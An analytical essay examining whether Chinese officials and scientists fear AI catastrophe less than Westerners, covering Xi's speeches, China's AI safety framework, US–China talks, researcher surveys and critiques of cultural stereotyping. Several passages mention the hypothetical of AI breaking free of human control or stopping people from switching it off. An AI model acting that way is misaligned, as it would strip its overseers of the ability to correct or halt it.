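In April 2025 the Politburo, the Communist Party's inner leadership, held its second study session on AI. The official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response. Xi also told the leadership at the session to mobilise resources nationwide and give priority to practical applications, according to Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI* (2025).

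Xi's call in a July 2026 speech to "forestall loss of control" was his first known mention of a loss of control specific to AI, according to Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in DigiChina's *Forum*. He had given a similar warning in January, but about future technologies in general. In the July speech he also said that AI must be "always under human control", and asked how people should get along with "thinking machines".

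Just before the passage on loss of control, Xi quoted an ancient saying that a wise man adapts to changes. Bing Song expects such teachings to make people less likely to panic about AI. Xi followed the saying with a demand for more precise oversight, but most of his speech was about growth, open-source models and help for developing countries. He also compared AI with the steam engine, electricity and the internet, which have never acted to stop people from correcting them.

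The most specific official language is in the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 of September 2025. According to China Daily (2025), the framework says it cannot be ruled out that AI might one day become self-aware and try to break free of human control. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* notes that the first version, released a year earlier, already mentioned self-aware AI beyond human control as an extreme scenario. The new version adds an appendix of principles for trustworthy AI. The first principle, according to Sheehan and Singer, is that people should build human control into the critical stages of AI systems and keep the final decision. The framework suggests circuit breakers and "one-click control" for "extreme situations".

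Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, explained the framework in writing for Chinese readers. He considered the discussion of extreme risks one of its most important updates, because it brought existential risks into policy, including AI that develops uncontrollable behaviour.

The proposed remedy is less convincing than the diagnosis, because a single off switch helps only while the machine cannot stop people from using it. The drafters also link the danger to self-awareness, a weakness their argument shares with Zhao Tingyang's.

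In the DigiChina forum, Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, a political-risk consultancy, attributes the change in official language to the progress of Chinese models. When these lagged behind American ones, Chinese decision-makers saw the safety of the underlying models as a distant, low-priority problem. As the models approached the frontier, officials voiced more concern. If she is right, officials were calm because they thought the danger was far off, which is also how Chan explains the calm of Chinese developers.

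### China's AI safety association

Britain and the United States announced government institutes to test advanced AI in November 2023. China's counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, appeared in February 2025 at an event held alongside the Paris AI summit. MIRI dates its founding to June 2025, the month Singer and colleagues published their study of it. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, announced the association, and its leading figures include Yao, Xue and Zeng.

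The document presented at the launch proposes "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that may pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans". Its Chinese text also uses a term for existential risk, *shengcunxing fengxian* (生存性风险), that is almost the same as the one Gittings found mainly in translations. This is only a partial exception to his finding, because the document was written for a summit in Paris.

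Singer and colleagues conclude that several of the association's experts are genuinely worried, and that its creation was a victory for people who had long warned about catastrophic risks. They also describe these experts as a minority among the people who shape Chinese AI policy. They think the government backed the association mainly because it wanted a place in international discussions.

The association's design supports that judgement. It is a network of existing institutions, and when Singer and colleagues wrote, it appeared to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own. Britain's institute started with £50 million a year and had more than 100 staff. The Chinese association's website was only in English, and its name puts "safety" before "development" in English but after it in Chinese.

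However, some of the activity is domestic. Several member institutions test AI models, including to see whether they would help a user make dangerous chemicals. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed safety commitments through an industry alliance guided by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. These actions are better evidence of concern than an English-language website, although the commitments are voluntary.

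### Talks with the United States

American and Chinese officials first held government talks on AI in May 2024. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the United States sent technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while China sent foreign-policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls. If the Chinese government had considered extinction a pressing danger, it would probably have sent technical experts too.

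Two years later the governments tried again. After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China's foreign ministry said that he and Xi had agreed to a dialogue on AI (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Teams from the two countries discussed AI during trade consultations in September (Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). At a summit in Washington later that month, the leaders agreed on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

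The dialogue is less concerned with superhuman machines than its name suggests. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general, and the White House said that Xi had agreed to use it, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Describing the agenda on 10 November, Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. They had also agreed to alert each other directly to serious incidents, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported.

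After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This extends a narrower understanding from November 2024, when Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that AI should not control nuclear weapons. But a government might want a human in the chain of command because it fears a faulty sensor or a misread signal rather than a machine with aims of its own.

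China's own account of the Shenzhen meeting was broader. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites Xinhua's report that Xi asked Trump to work with him to "ensure that AI remains under human control". Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reports that, on the same trip, Trump called the technology almost entirely positive but said that people should be careful, and rejected any "globalist" regulation of it. If leaders' remarks that week were taken as evidence of national temperament, they would suggest that Americans were calmer about AI than the Chinese.

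### Words for foreign audiences

Defenders of the cultural explanation can reply that Chinese officials talk about catastrophe because foreigners like to hear it. Xi's speech supports this view, because he used it to promote a new international AI organisation based in Shanghai, and fear of a shared danger gives other countries a reason to join. Lu also thinks that as Chinese models catch up, Chinese leaders have more incentive to show they share international concerns. She leaves open whether the shift is strategic or opportunistic.

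This reply works less well for the governance framework. The drafters did publish an official English translation, and said the first version was meant to carry out a Chinese diplomatic initiative. But they released the second version during China's annual cybersecurity week, a domestic event, rather than at the United Nations General Assembly a week later. Sheehan and Singer judge that it is mainly for Chinese regulators, standards bodies and developers, who had already begun turning the first version into technical standards.

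Officials can also be sincere when their statements serve their interests. Western governments likewise promote safety institutes that bring them influence, and few people conclude that their scientists are unconcerned. Actions that sacrifice commercial gain would be better evidence than speeches or suspicions about motives. If China required its companies to delay a profitable model because it failed a test for loss of control, the decision would be hard to explain as diplomacy. China's published rules do not go that far, and its binding rules on AI have mainly aimed to control politically sensitive content.

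### What "safety" and "control" mean

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security. An official who calls for AI *anquan* may be thinking of an AI system that escapes human control, a hacked server or a chatbot that criticises the Party. Translators have to choose one English word, and "AI safety" suggests catastrophe to many English readers. In July 2024, for example, the Party's leadership called for a system to supervise AI safety, alongside measures on pandemics and cybersecurity. The official explanation mentioned concerns other than catastrophe, namely jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations.

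The word "control" is also ambiguous. Arcesati points out that "controllable" (*kekong*, 可控) is a standard term in Chinese AI policy that can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. "Loss of control" (*shikong*, 失控) is more specific. She thinks Xi probably meant that AI systems might run amok, but finds it unclear whether Chinese leaders worry about misaligned goals as AI safety researchers do. The day before Xi's speech, the Party's main theoretical journal published an essay that seems to favour a wider idea of human control, which includes preserving people's judgement and power as they come to rely on machines.

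A reader can often tell what officials mean by *anquan* from the remedy they propose. If they propose filtering answers, they probably mean political security. If they propose removing data on biological weapons from a model's training, they are worried about terrorists. A circuit breaker for an AI system that acts on its own makes sense only if they are worried about the system itself. By this test, the framework contains all three concerns, and a critic can cite the third without claiming that every mention of *anquan* is about extinction.

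Political and existential worries can overlap. Sheehan and Singer observe that an AI system that escapes human control also escapes the Party's control. Even an official who cares only about the Party's power would therefore have good reason to fear such a system.

### Foreign training

Another reply is that the worried scientists learned their fear in the West. Yao has doctorates from Harvard and the University of Illinois and taught at several American universities. Xue has a doctorate from Carnegie Mellon, and Zhang has one from George Washington University and worked for Microsoft for many years. On this view, their fear is evidence of how American education affects Chinese people rather than of what Chinese culture permits.

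Xue and Yao are unlikely to have acquired their fear of AI in the United States. Xue returned to China in 1996 and Yao in 2004, when very few computer scientists anywhere believed that AI might soon threaten humanity. Zeng took his degrees in Beijing, so an American education doesn't explain his views either.

They were more likely persuaded later, through papers, conferences and foreign colleagues. Singer and colleagues describe the spread of AI safety in China in roughly this way. Some Chinese technical experts were concerned by the late 2010s, and international meetings then gave the subject more weight at home. If an argument can persuade people raised in China once they have heard it, that supports an explanation based on information rather than culture. A defender of the cultural explanation would have to add that Chinese listeners are harder to persuade than others, which nobody has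 tested.

Foreign training also affects who gets noticed. Organisers of international meetings invite English speakers they already know, so their guests tend to have studied abroad. Researchers who publish only in Chinese could be more worried than Yao or not worried at all, and the list of signatures would be the same either way.

### A fair comparison with Western researchers

The best available survey suggests that most Western scientists are not frightened of AI, or at least that extinction is not their main concern. If most were frightened, a few frightened Chinese scientists would look unrepresentative. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports the survey, for which a team at University College London emailed almost 100,000 researchers who had published AI papers and analysed 4,260 responses. The team collected the responses between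 20 June and 22 July 2024, the same weeks in which Yao warned his Shanghai audience.

When asked what worried them most about AI, 3.4 percent of the researchers who answered named existential risk and 4 percent named alignment or control, though some answers may have been counted in both categories. The most common answer was malicious use, at 10.6 percent, followed by misuse and misinformation. Yao's warning is therefore unusual among AI researchers in general, and if most of his Chinese colleagues are silent about extinction, their silence would not need an explanation specific to China.

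But someone who put the chance of extinction at 5 percent might still name fraud as their greatest worry, because fraud is happening now. AI Impacts, an American research group, asked 2,778 researchers a different question in 2023. Depending on the wording, between 38 and 51 percent gave at least a one-in-ten chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. O'Donovan and colleagues object that such questions treat researchers as able to forecast and leave no room for other ways of thinking about risk. This is a reasonable objection to using the answers as predictions, but the answers still show that many researchers take the possibility seriously. A critic could make Western researchers look calm by quoting the first survey or alarmed by quoting the second.

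Neither result settles whether Chinese researchers differ from Western ones. Roughly 300 of the London team's respondents, about 8 percent of those who gave a country, worked in China. If they answered like everyone else, about ten would have named existential risk, which is too few for a useful comparison. The team also published no separate results for China and ran the survey only in English. People working in China who answer English surveys are presumably closer to Yao's circle than the average Chinese engineer is.

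A 2016 AI Impacts survey divided researchers by where they had studied as undergraduates. Those who had studied in Asia expected machines to outperform people at every task in about 30 years, while those who had studied in North America expected it to take about 74. This counts somewhat against the view that Chinese culture makes researchers doubt that machines will surpass them, though Asia includes more than China and the survey is ten years old. The result also doesn't show whether the researchers feared such machines. To find out, AI Impacts would need to divide its answers on extinction in the same way, and nobody seems to have published such a breakdown.

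## The charge of stereotyping and the replies to it

Critics call statements such as "the Chinese do not fear AI" stereotypes, and some call them Orientalist, but their objections differ. Some say these accounts are false because people in China disagree with one another. Andrew Yao, for example, has warned about AI. Others object to inferring what living people think from classical texts. Still others say the accounts are popular because they are politically useful. An account can be open to only one of these criticisms, and a claim that suits a government may still be true.

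### Orientalism and techno-Orientalism

In a passage from *Orientalism* (1978) reproduced by The Victorian Web, the Palestinian-American literary scholar Edward Said gives the word three related meanings. The first is the academic study of the Orient. The second is a "style of thought" that starts from a basic distinction between East and West and uses it to build theories about the Orient's people, customs and "mind". The third is the institutions through which Europeans, from about the late eighteenth century, described, taught, settled and ruled the Orient. Said counted Dante, Victor Hugo and Karl Marx among those who accepted the distinction between East and West, so a writer can be an Orientalist in his sense without being hostile or working for an empire.

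Many cultural explanations of Chinese calm about AI fit Said's description of Orientalism as a style of thought, because they begin with an East and a West and then look for the difference. They fit his third meaning, which concerns domination, much less well, because praising China's attitude to robots does not help anyone rule China. A critic who calls such an explanation Orientalist should say which meaning applies, because the word otherwise suggests colonial domination even where there is evidence only of a crude contrast.

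David Morley and Kevin Robins introduced the term "techno-Orientalism" in the 1990s to describe how Western writers had reacted to Japan's industrial success. Roh, Huang and Niu, in *Technologizing Orientalism*, define it as imagining Asia and Asians in "hypo- or hypertechnological terms", that is, as having too little technology or too much. Their early example is Dr Fu Manchu, the villain whom the British novelist Sax Rohmer created in 1912. He commands all the resources of science, yet he plots to kidnap European engineers because China lacks its own. Roh and colleagues contrast Western images of Japan and China in the phrase "Japan creates technology, but China is the technology". In the 1980s, Western writers pictured Japan as the place where the future was being invented, and when they turned to China a decade later, they pictured a vast workforce.

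A more flattering version is Sinofuturism, the idea that China is the future or that the future will come from China. De Seta, in *Sinofuturism as Inverse Orientalism*, traces the term to a 2003 essay by the musician and theorist Steve Goodman. He criticises it by drawing on the anthropologist Johannes Fabian, who noticed that anthropologists lived alongside the people they studied and then wrote about them as if they belonged to another time. Orientalists placed China in the past and Sinofuturists place it in the future, so in both cases readers do not have to think of it as a country in the present, with the usual disagreements. De Seta adds that scholars often specify that they study "contemporary" China, whereas nobody feels the need to specify this about Italy.

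Virginia Conn, who edited the journal issue in which de Seta's essay appeared, says in *Sinofuturism and Chinese Science Fiction* that Western observers mostly applied the label "sinofuturism" to China from outside. In *Immediate Pasts and Soon-to-be Futures*, she cites the scholar Yunying Huang, who searched for the term in Chinese in 2020 and found only one conversation and one workshop. Conn and de Seta say that artists and writers in China have since adopted the term for their own purposes.

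These critics are not writing about AI catastrophe, but de Seta's point applies to some explanations of Chinese calm. These explanations attribute the calm both to Zhuangzi's influence and to people already living in the future, which places them in the past and the future instead of the present. Neither description fits a taxi driver in Wuhan who is worried about robotaxis this year. De Seta calls his criticism "a warning rather than a veto", and it does not show that any particular claim about Chinese attitudes is false.

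### Whether China is of one mind

The most direct objection is that there is no single Chinese attitude to explain. Whittaker, Ahmed and Kak make it in their introduction to an essay series for AI Now, an American research institute critical of large technology companies. They say the usual accounts "paint China as a monolith" and treat the state as the only actor. Such accounts leave out gig workers who protest about their conditions and residents who argue over facial recognition at the gates of their housing complexes. The German think tank MERICS similarly found, in *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*, that local governments, companies, academics and the public all influence Chinese AI ethics and have different interests. Scientists who speak about AI's dangers are also more varied than foreign coverage suggests. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* describes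 three vocal ones, Huang Tiejun, Zhou Bowen and Zhang Bo, who receive less attention abroad than some of their colleagues.

Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh, Jess Whittlestone, Yang Liu, Zeng Yi and Zhe Liu made a more careful version of the objection in a 2020 paper about cooperation on AI ethics between East Asia and the West. They argued that people usually underestimate how much misunderstanding undermines trust, relative to real disagreement, but they did not claim that misunderstanding matters more. Gabbott's *The Bumpy Road Toward Global AI Governance* describes the paper for general readers.

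Their main example is the assumption, common among Western writers, that people in China don't value privacy and that companies there may collect whatever data they like. Yet by 2019 the Chinese government had reportedly banned more than 100 apps for misusing personal data. Jeffrey Ding, who translates Chinese writing on AI, told Fortune (2019) that privacy from the government and privacy from companies are separate matters, and that Chinese consumers are wary of companies that are careless with their data. ÓhÉigeartaigh and his colleagues say that Chinese observers, for their part, tend to treat the West as just America, and so overlook how much Americans and Europeans differ over privacy.

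Translation can also make a policy sound more menacing. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, says that China's 2017 AI plan aimed to make the country *a* global centre of AI innovation by 2030. A widely used English translation rendered this as "the world's primary AI innovation center". Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief, told an audience in 2017 that China would dominate the industry by 2030 and that the Chinese government had said so.

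These cases show that some supposed differences in values came from poor information, but not how many. ÓhÉigeartaigh and his colleagues accept that deep disagreements remain, for example over the relationship between the individual and the state. They do not discuss AI catastrophe, and the AI Now and MERICS publications are also about ethics and regulation in general. This work gives a reason to distrust statements about what "the Chinese" value, but surveys are needed to settle whether people in China worry less about catastrophe.

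### From old books to living people

*Machine Decision Is Not Final* (2025), edited by Greenspan, Konior and colleagues, comes closest to answering Bing Song directly. According to NYU Shanghai's page on the book, it aims to look at AI in China "beyond the clichés". It includes the essay on the dark forest theory of intelligence. An excerpt in Big Think responds to Song's claim that China does not fear AI by pointing out that she relies on schools of thought whose early followers often condemned machines.

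The excerpt also shows how many Daoist and Buddhist examples a writer can choose from. Besides the gardener who refused to use a well-sweep, Daoists have Cook Ding, who carves an ox effortlessly by following the natural gaps in its body. His skill arguably resembles machine learning, in which a system finds patterns without being given rules. Gai Fei, the Daoist philosopher who suggested "Digital Celestials", points to alchemists who ate crystals and metals, hoping to make their bodies metallic. Buddhists now have smartphone rituals and robot monks.

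With so many texts available, it is too easy to explain a survey result after seeing it. A writer who has read that Chinese respondents are optimistic can quote Gai's alchemists, but could have quoted the gardener if the respondents had been terrified. A passage chosen to match the result does not explain it. The excerpt itself concludes that attitudes to AI inside and outside China are "ambivalent and contradictory", which is safe but does not help explain the gap between Chinese and American answers to Ipsos.

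*Between the Human and the Machinic*, another chapter in the volume, questions whether there is a distinctively Chinese AI at all. It is about Qian Xuesen, the rocket scientist who developed his own version of cybernetics from the 1950s and later took up "somatic science", a pseudoscience of the human body. According to the chapter's abstract, neither Qian's importance nor the existence of several separate histories of AI can be taken for granted.

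People draw the same inference from the work of living authors. In the journal issue that Conn introduced, Gwennaël Gaffric, who translated Liu Cixin's *Three-Body* trilogy into French, says that many American media outlets read Liu to find out how "the Chinese" see the future. He calls this an Orientalist confusion between what a book contains and where its author comes from. Few people have treated *The Terminator* as a guide to Canadian views on machines, although its director, James Cameron, was born in Ontario.

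Old ideas can influence modern people through schools, proverbs, temples and grandparents, and historians can sometimes trace the route. The maxim that those who fall behind get beaten, for example, can be traced from Stalin to Mao and then to Chinese classrooms. Nobody has traced a comparable route from Zhang Zai's description of all things as his companions to a student's answer about superintelligence, and the critics are right to ask for one.

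### Culture as an excuse

In *Cultural Differences as Excuses?* (2020), the philosopher Pak-Hang Wong describes two ways in which "malignant actors" can use culture to escape ethical demands. They can say that the local culture lacks a certain value, such as privacy, or that it holds a conflicting one, such as a belief that state intervention is good. Wong is writing about AI ethics in general, but both excuses would also apply to catastrophic risk. A government that did not want to test its most capable models could say that its people do not share the Western fear of losing control, or that they prefer living in harmony with machines to controlling them.

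Governments made similar arguments about human rights in the 1990s, when Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore and Mahathir Mohamad of Malaysia appealed to "Asian values". Kim Dae-jung, a South Korean dissident who later became president, replied in 1994 that, according to Mengzi, people may overthrow a bad king. Lee and Kim could both claim Confucian support because each chose the part of Confucianism that suited him. *The Validity of a Cultural Approach to Human Rights*, a 1996 Carnegie Council article, quotes a similar complaint about selective uses of culture that merely please "power elites". It adds that governments seldom use culture to justify slavery, genocide or arbitrary killing. If that holds for AI, we should expect officials to cite culture more often when defending surveillance than when discussing extinction.

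Harmony has a special place in official Chinese discussions of AI ethics, according to the British innovation foundation Nesta, though Chinese experts debate how to apply it. *AI for Social Good, AI for Datong* (Wong 2021) discusses the "Tech for Good" vision of the Chinese government and technology companies alongside *datong* (大同), the classical ideal of a great unity that Kang Youwei hoped machines would help bring about. Such language can protect a policy from criticism. If officials present a face scanner as part of an ancient ideal, a resident who objects to having one at her gate can seem to be rejecting her own civilisation.

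The argument becomes circular if the government deletes complaints about AI and then cites the lack of complaints as evidence of a harmonious culture. Lawfare reports that Chinese censors have deleted articles on whether China is becoming an "AI island" cut off from the world, and others on the danger that AI will lower the quality of creative work.

There is less evidence that the Chinese government uses culture to explain calm about *catastrophe*. Xinhua did not mention Confucius when it explained Chinese optimism about AI. Xi quoted an ancient saying in his Shanghai speech, but he used it to call for closer oversight. The excerpt from *Machine Decision Is Not Final* says only that arguments for a natural sympathy between AI and Chinese philosophy "can easily serve" business interests and geopolitical ambitions. It gives no example of an official using them this way.

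Japan is a clearer case of a country using foreign flattery for nationalist ends. Roh and colleagues cite the scholar Kumiko Sato on *nihonjinron*, a belief in essential Japanese superiority that had supported the country's imperial project. The belief lost credibility after 1945 but revived in the 1980s, when American cyberpunk novels portrayed Japan as the home of the future. Foreigners who praise China's ancient readiness for superintelligence could encourage a similar belief there, whatever they intend.

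### The claim that China will never slow down

In the West, the main political use of these ideas is to oppose limits on AI. In an essay against AI safety regulation, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes him and traces the spread of such arguments through newspaper advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings. According to the AI Now Institute, companies and national security officials also use the race with China to resist competition and privacy rules. In 2018, for example, Mark Zuckerberg told a Senate hearing that some privacy requirements for facial recognition could leave American companies behind Chinese ones. ÓhÉigeartaigh told Gabbott that if there is a race, it is between American technology companies.

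Some of these arguments treat China as having a single will. Herman, writing for the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, refers to "China's obsession with AI" as a means of social control and of remaking the world in China's image. McInerney (2024), in *Yellow Techno-Peril*, links AI arms race rhetoric to older racial fears of China and to Samuel Huntington's idea of a clash of civilisations. She thinks earlier critics of that rhetoric focused on its effects on international relations and AI safety.

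Even if people in China do not fear AI, it does not follow that a slowdown there is impossible. That conclusion assumes that the Chinese government follows public feeling and that fear of catastrophe is the only reason to slow down, and both assumptions are doubtful. China's cabinet asked local governments to be prudent about deploying AI out of concern for jobs, and Chinese officials might restrain a powerful system to protect the Party's control. ÓhÉigeartaigh also argues in The Wire China that China "does not appear to be racing" towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can match people at most intellectual work.

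However, the argument for racing does not depend on a stereotype. Any two rivals who cannot check on each other may each be afraid to stop first, even if they share a language and a religion. In the 2017 debate in Shanghai, Lin Longnian made the same argument about American and British scientists. Even if everyone agreed that Chinese culture was irrelevant, people who want a slowdown would still have to explain how each side could verify that the other had stopped.

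The critics have political aims too. AI Now wants tighter regulation of American companies, and ÓhÉigeartaigh and his colleagues want international cooperation. Both aims are easier to defend if people in China share Western concerns. Having these aims doesn't make the critics wrong, but it is a reason to check their evidence, as it is with Andreessen's.

### When Chinese scholars make the claim

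Many people who use Chinese culture to explain attitudes to AI are themselves Chinese, including Song, Liang Fang of Concordia AI and several of the philosophers in Song's book. Pascale Fung, who led an AI research centre at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, also stresses cultural differences in *Can China and Europe find common ground on AI ethics?* (2021). Calling these scholars Orientalists would be odd, because one of Said's main complaints was that Westerners denied people in the East the chance to represent themselves. A Western critic who tells a Beijing philosopher not to generalise about her own tradition comes close to denying her that chance.

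The critics reply that people can stereotype themselves. De Seta says that inside China, Sinofuturism lends itself to a "self-orientalizing celebration of national success". People also have commercial reasons to stereotype themselves. Conn thinks Chinese science fiction authors have to cater to Western assumptions if they want readers abroad to understand them, and Gaffric says French publishers ask for "Chinese" dystopias and are hard to interest in anything that doesn't match their idea of China. Philosophers may face the same pressure, since an editor in Los Angeles who wants an essay on China and AI will probably prefer one about Daoism to one about the price of computing power.

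This may explain why such essays are common in English, but it is a weak argument against Song's book, which was first published in Chinese for readers in China. Her being Chinese does not settle whether her claim is true. A Chinese philosopher has probably read more of the classics than a foreign critic, but she has no special access to what ordinary people in China think about human extinction.

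Zeng Yi can be placed on both sides of this debate. He co-wrote the 2020 paper, which says that treating Eastern and Western ethics as fundamentally opposed is an oversimplification. He also helped draft the Beijing AI Principles of 2019, which refer to a philosophy of "optimising symbiosis". According to Nesta, he explained this phrase by the Chinese idea of harmony, in which forms of life evolve together rather than compete. The two positions are consistent if harmony is a Chinese reason for a rule that other people can support for their own reasons.

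### Tendencies and essences

Critics also charge cultural claims with essentialism, which means treating a culture as one fixed thing that determines what its members think. The reply that such claims describe only tendencies answers this charge too, because a tendency allows for a great deal of overlap between cultures.

In the Melbourne survey, average worry about AI was 2.4 out of 5 in China and 3.0 in the United States. If answers in both countries followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of about one point, which is typical of such scales, a randomly chosen person from China would be more worried than a randomly chosen person from the United States about a third of the time. The gap is large enough to interest social scientists, but it would be a poor guide to how worried any particular person is.

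Song's cautious wording suggests that she means a tendency. Krikke's claim about a whole civilisation is harder to read this way, because it is unclear what share of its members would have to disagree before he withdrew it. An author who means a tendency should also expect it to change. Average worry was the same in China and America as recently as 2022, which would be strange if the level in either country reflected an unchanging essence.

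### Passing off Western worries as universal

The defenders' best reply is that denying cultural differences can be parochial too. Few Beijing students agree that AI threatens humanity, but the questions they were asked were partly borrowed from American polls and may simply have been about someone else's main concern. A reader who overlooks this may think the students lack something Americans have. Wong similarly criticizes the human rights approach to AI, whose supporters present it as universal but have largely neglected cultural differences. He thinks the approach needs to take account of cultural values for both philosophical and practical reasons, and he does not want critics of cultural excuses to conclude that culture is irrelevant.

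ÓhÉigeartaigh and his colleagues take a partial answer from the philosopher John Rawls. People can reach an "overlapping consensus" when they support the same rule for different reasons. Buddhists, for instance, give human beings a less special place in the universe than many Western philosophers do, yet both can support human rights. Wong objected in 2009 that such rules risk becoming too vague to mean anything. ÓhÉigeartaigh and his colleagues reply that a rule is stronger when several traditions support it independently.

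Gabbott gives an example from the other direction. Sarah Bosscha, who compares European and Chinese AI law, thinks the two differ most in that Europe has no equivalent to Confucian harmony. But the Universal Declaration of Human Rights says that everyone has "duties to the community", and Bosscha thinks the European Union could reasonably name harmony in its own rules.

Wong's worry about thinness seems less serious for AI catastrophe than for a word like "dignity". The rule "Do not build a machine that nobody can switch off" is fairly specific. Zhao Tingyang can support it because the *Book of Changes* values the continuation of life, and a Christian can support it because God gave humans responsibility for the Earth. Neither has to share the other's reasons or level of fear. Few people anywhere think human extinction would be acceptable, so cultural differences are more likely to affect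 how probable people think it is, or how high they rank it among their other problems.

### Applying the same tests to Western fear

People who object to using Zhuangzi to explain Chinese calm about AI should also object to using the Bible and *Frankenstein* to explain Western fear of it. Krikke, Rees and openDemocracy all suggest some version of this. Historical material for the Western explanation is easy to find. The Big Think excerpt, for example, quotes a nineteenth-century German critic who called early photography blasphemous because God made man in his own image and no machine could capture that image.

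Western opinion is also divided, as the American polls and the London survey of AI researchers show. Worry about AI in Japan and enthusiasm for it in Nigeria are as hard to reconcile with explanations that attribute fear to Christianity as with those that attribute calm to Confucianism.

Inferring people's attitudes from texts is just as uncertain here. The German critic did not stop Europeans from having their photographs taken. Frankenstein's creature is made of flesh, and he becomes violent only after his maker abandons him. Christian ideas about the end of the world also support hope as easily as fear, since the Book of Revelation ends with a new heaven and a new earth. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), the religious studies scholar Robert Geraci found the influence of apocalyptic religion in engineers' promises that people would escape death by uploading their minds to computers. Because these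 ideas can explain both why some engineers long for superintelligence and why others dread it, they do not explain much about either attitude.

This account of Western fear also has political uses. In his essay warning about Chinese dominance, Andreessen compared people who worry about AI risk to an apocalyptic cult and placed them in a long Western tradition of such cults. This let him dismiss their fear without answering their arguments. But a computer scientist's argument that a machine might resist being switched off is no weaker if she first became anxious about AI in Sunday school.

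Said thought Western stereotypes of the East did special harm because they came with armies and colonial governments. Chinese stereotypes of the West have no comparable history. Some of Said's critics, according to the encyclopedia article *Orientalism (book)*, reply that all societies project ideas onto one another. Both points can be true. Power affects how much harm a stereotype does, but inferring a modern opinion from an old book is equally weak whether the opinion is Chinese or Western.

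### What a careful cultural claim would say

A writer can avoid the charge of stereotyping without giving up cultural explanations. She should name the people she means, such as adults in Chinese cities or philosophers in Beijing, and the fear she is explaining. She should report how much the groups differ and how much they overlap. If she cites an old idea, she should show how it reached people now living and measure whether they hold it. She should say what result would change her mind, preferably before she sees the data. She should also be willing to explain attitudes in her own country the same way.

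The claim "The Chinese do not fear AI because they see humanity as part of nature" fails nearly all of these tests. A better version, with an invented figure, might be: "Among adults in Chinese cities, those who see humans as part of nature are ten percentage points less likely to fear a permanent loss of control over AI than people of the same age and education who read the same news. We find a similar difference in Canada." Nobody has the data to support this yet, but a researcher could test it. If it is true, the Canadian result would show that the idea can calm people who are not Chinese.
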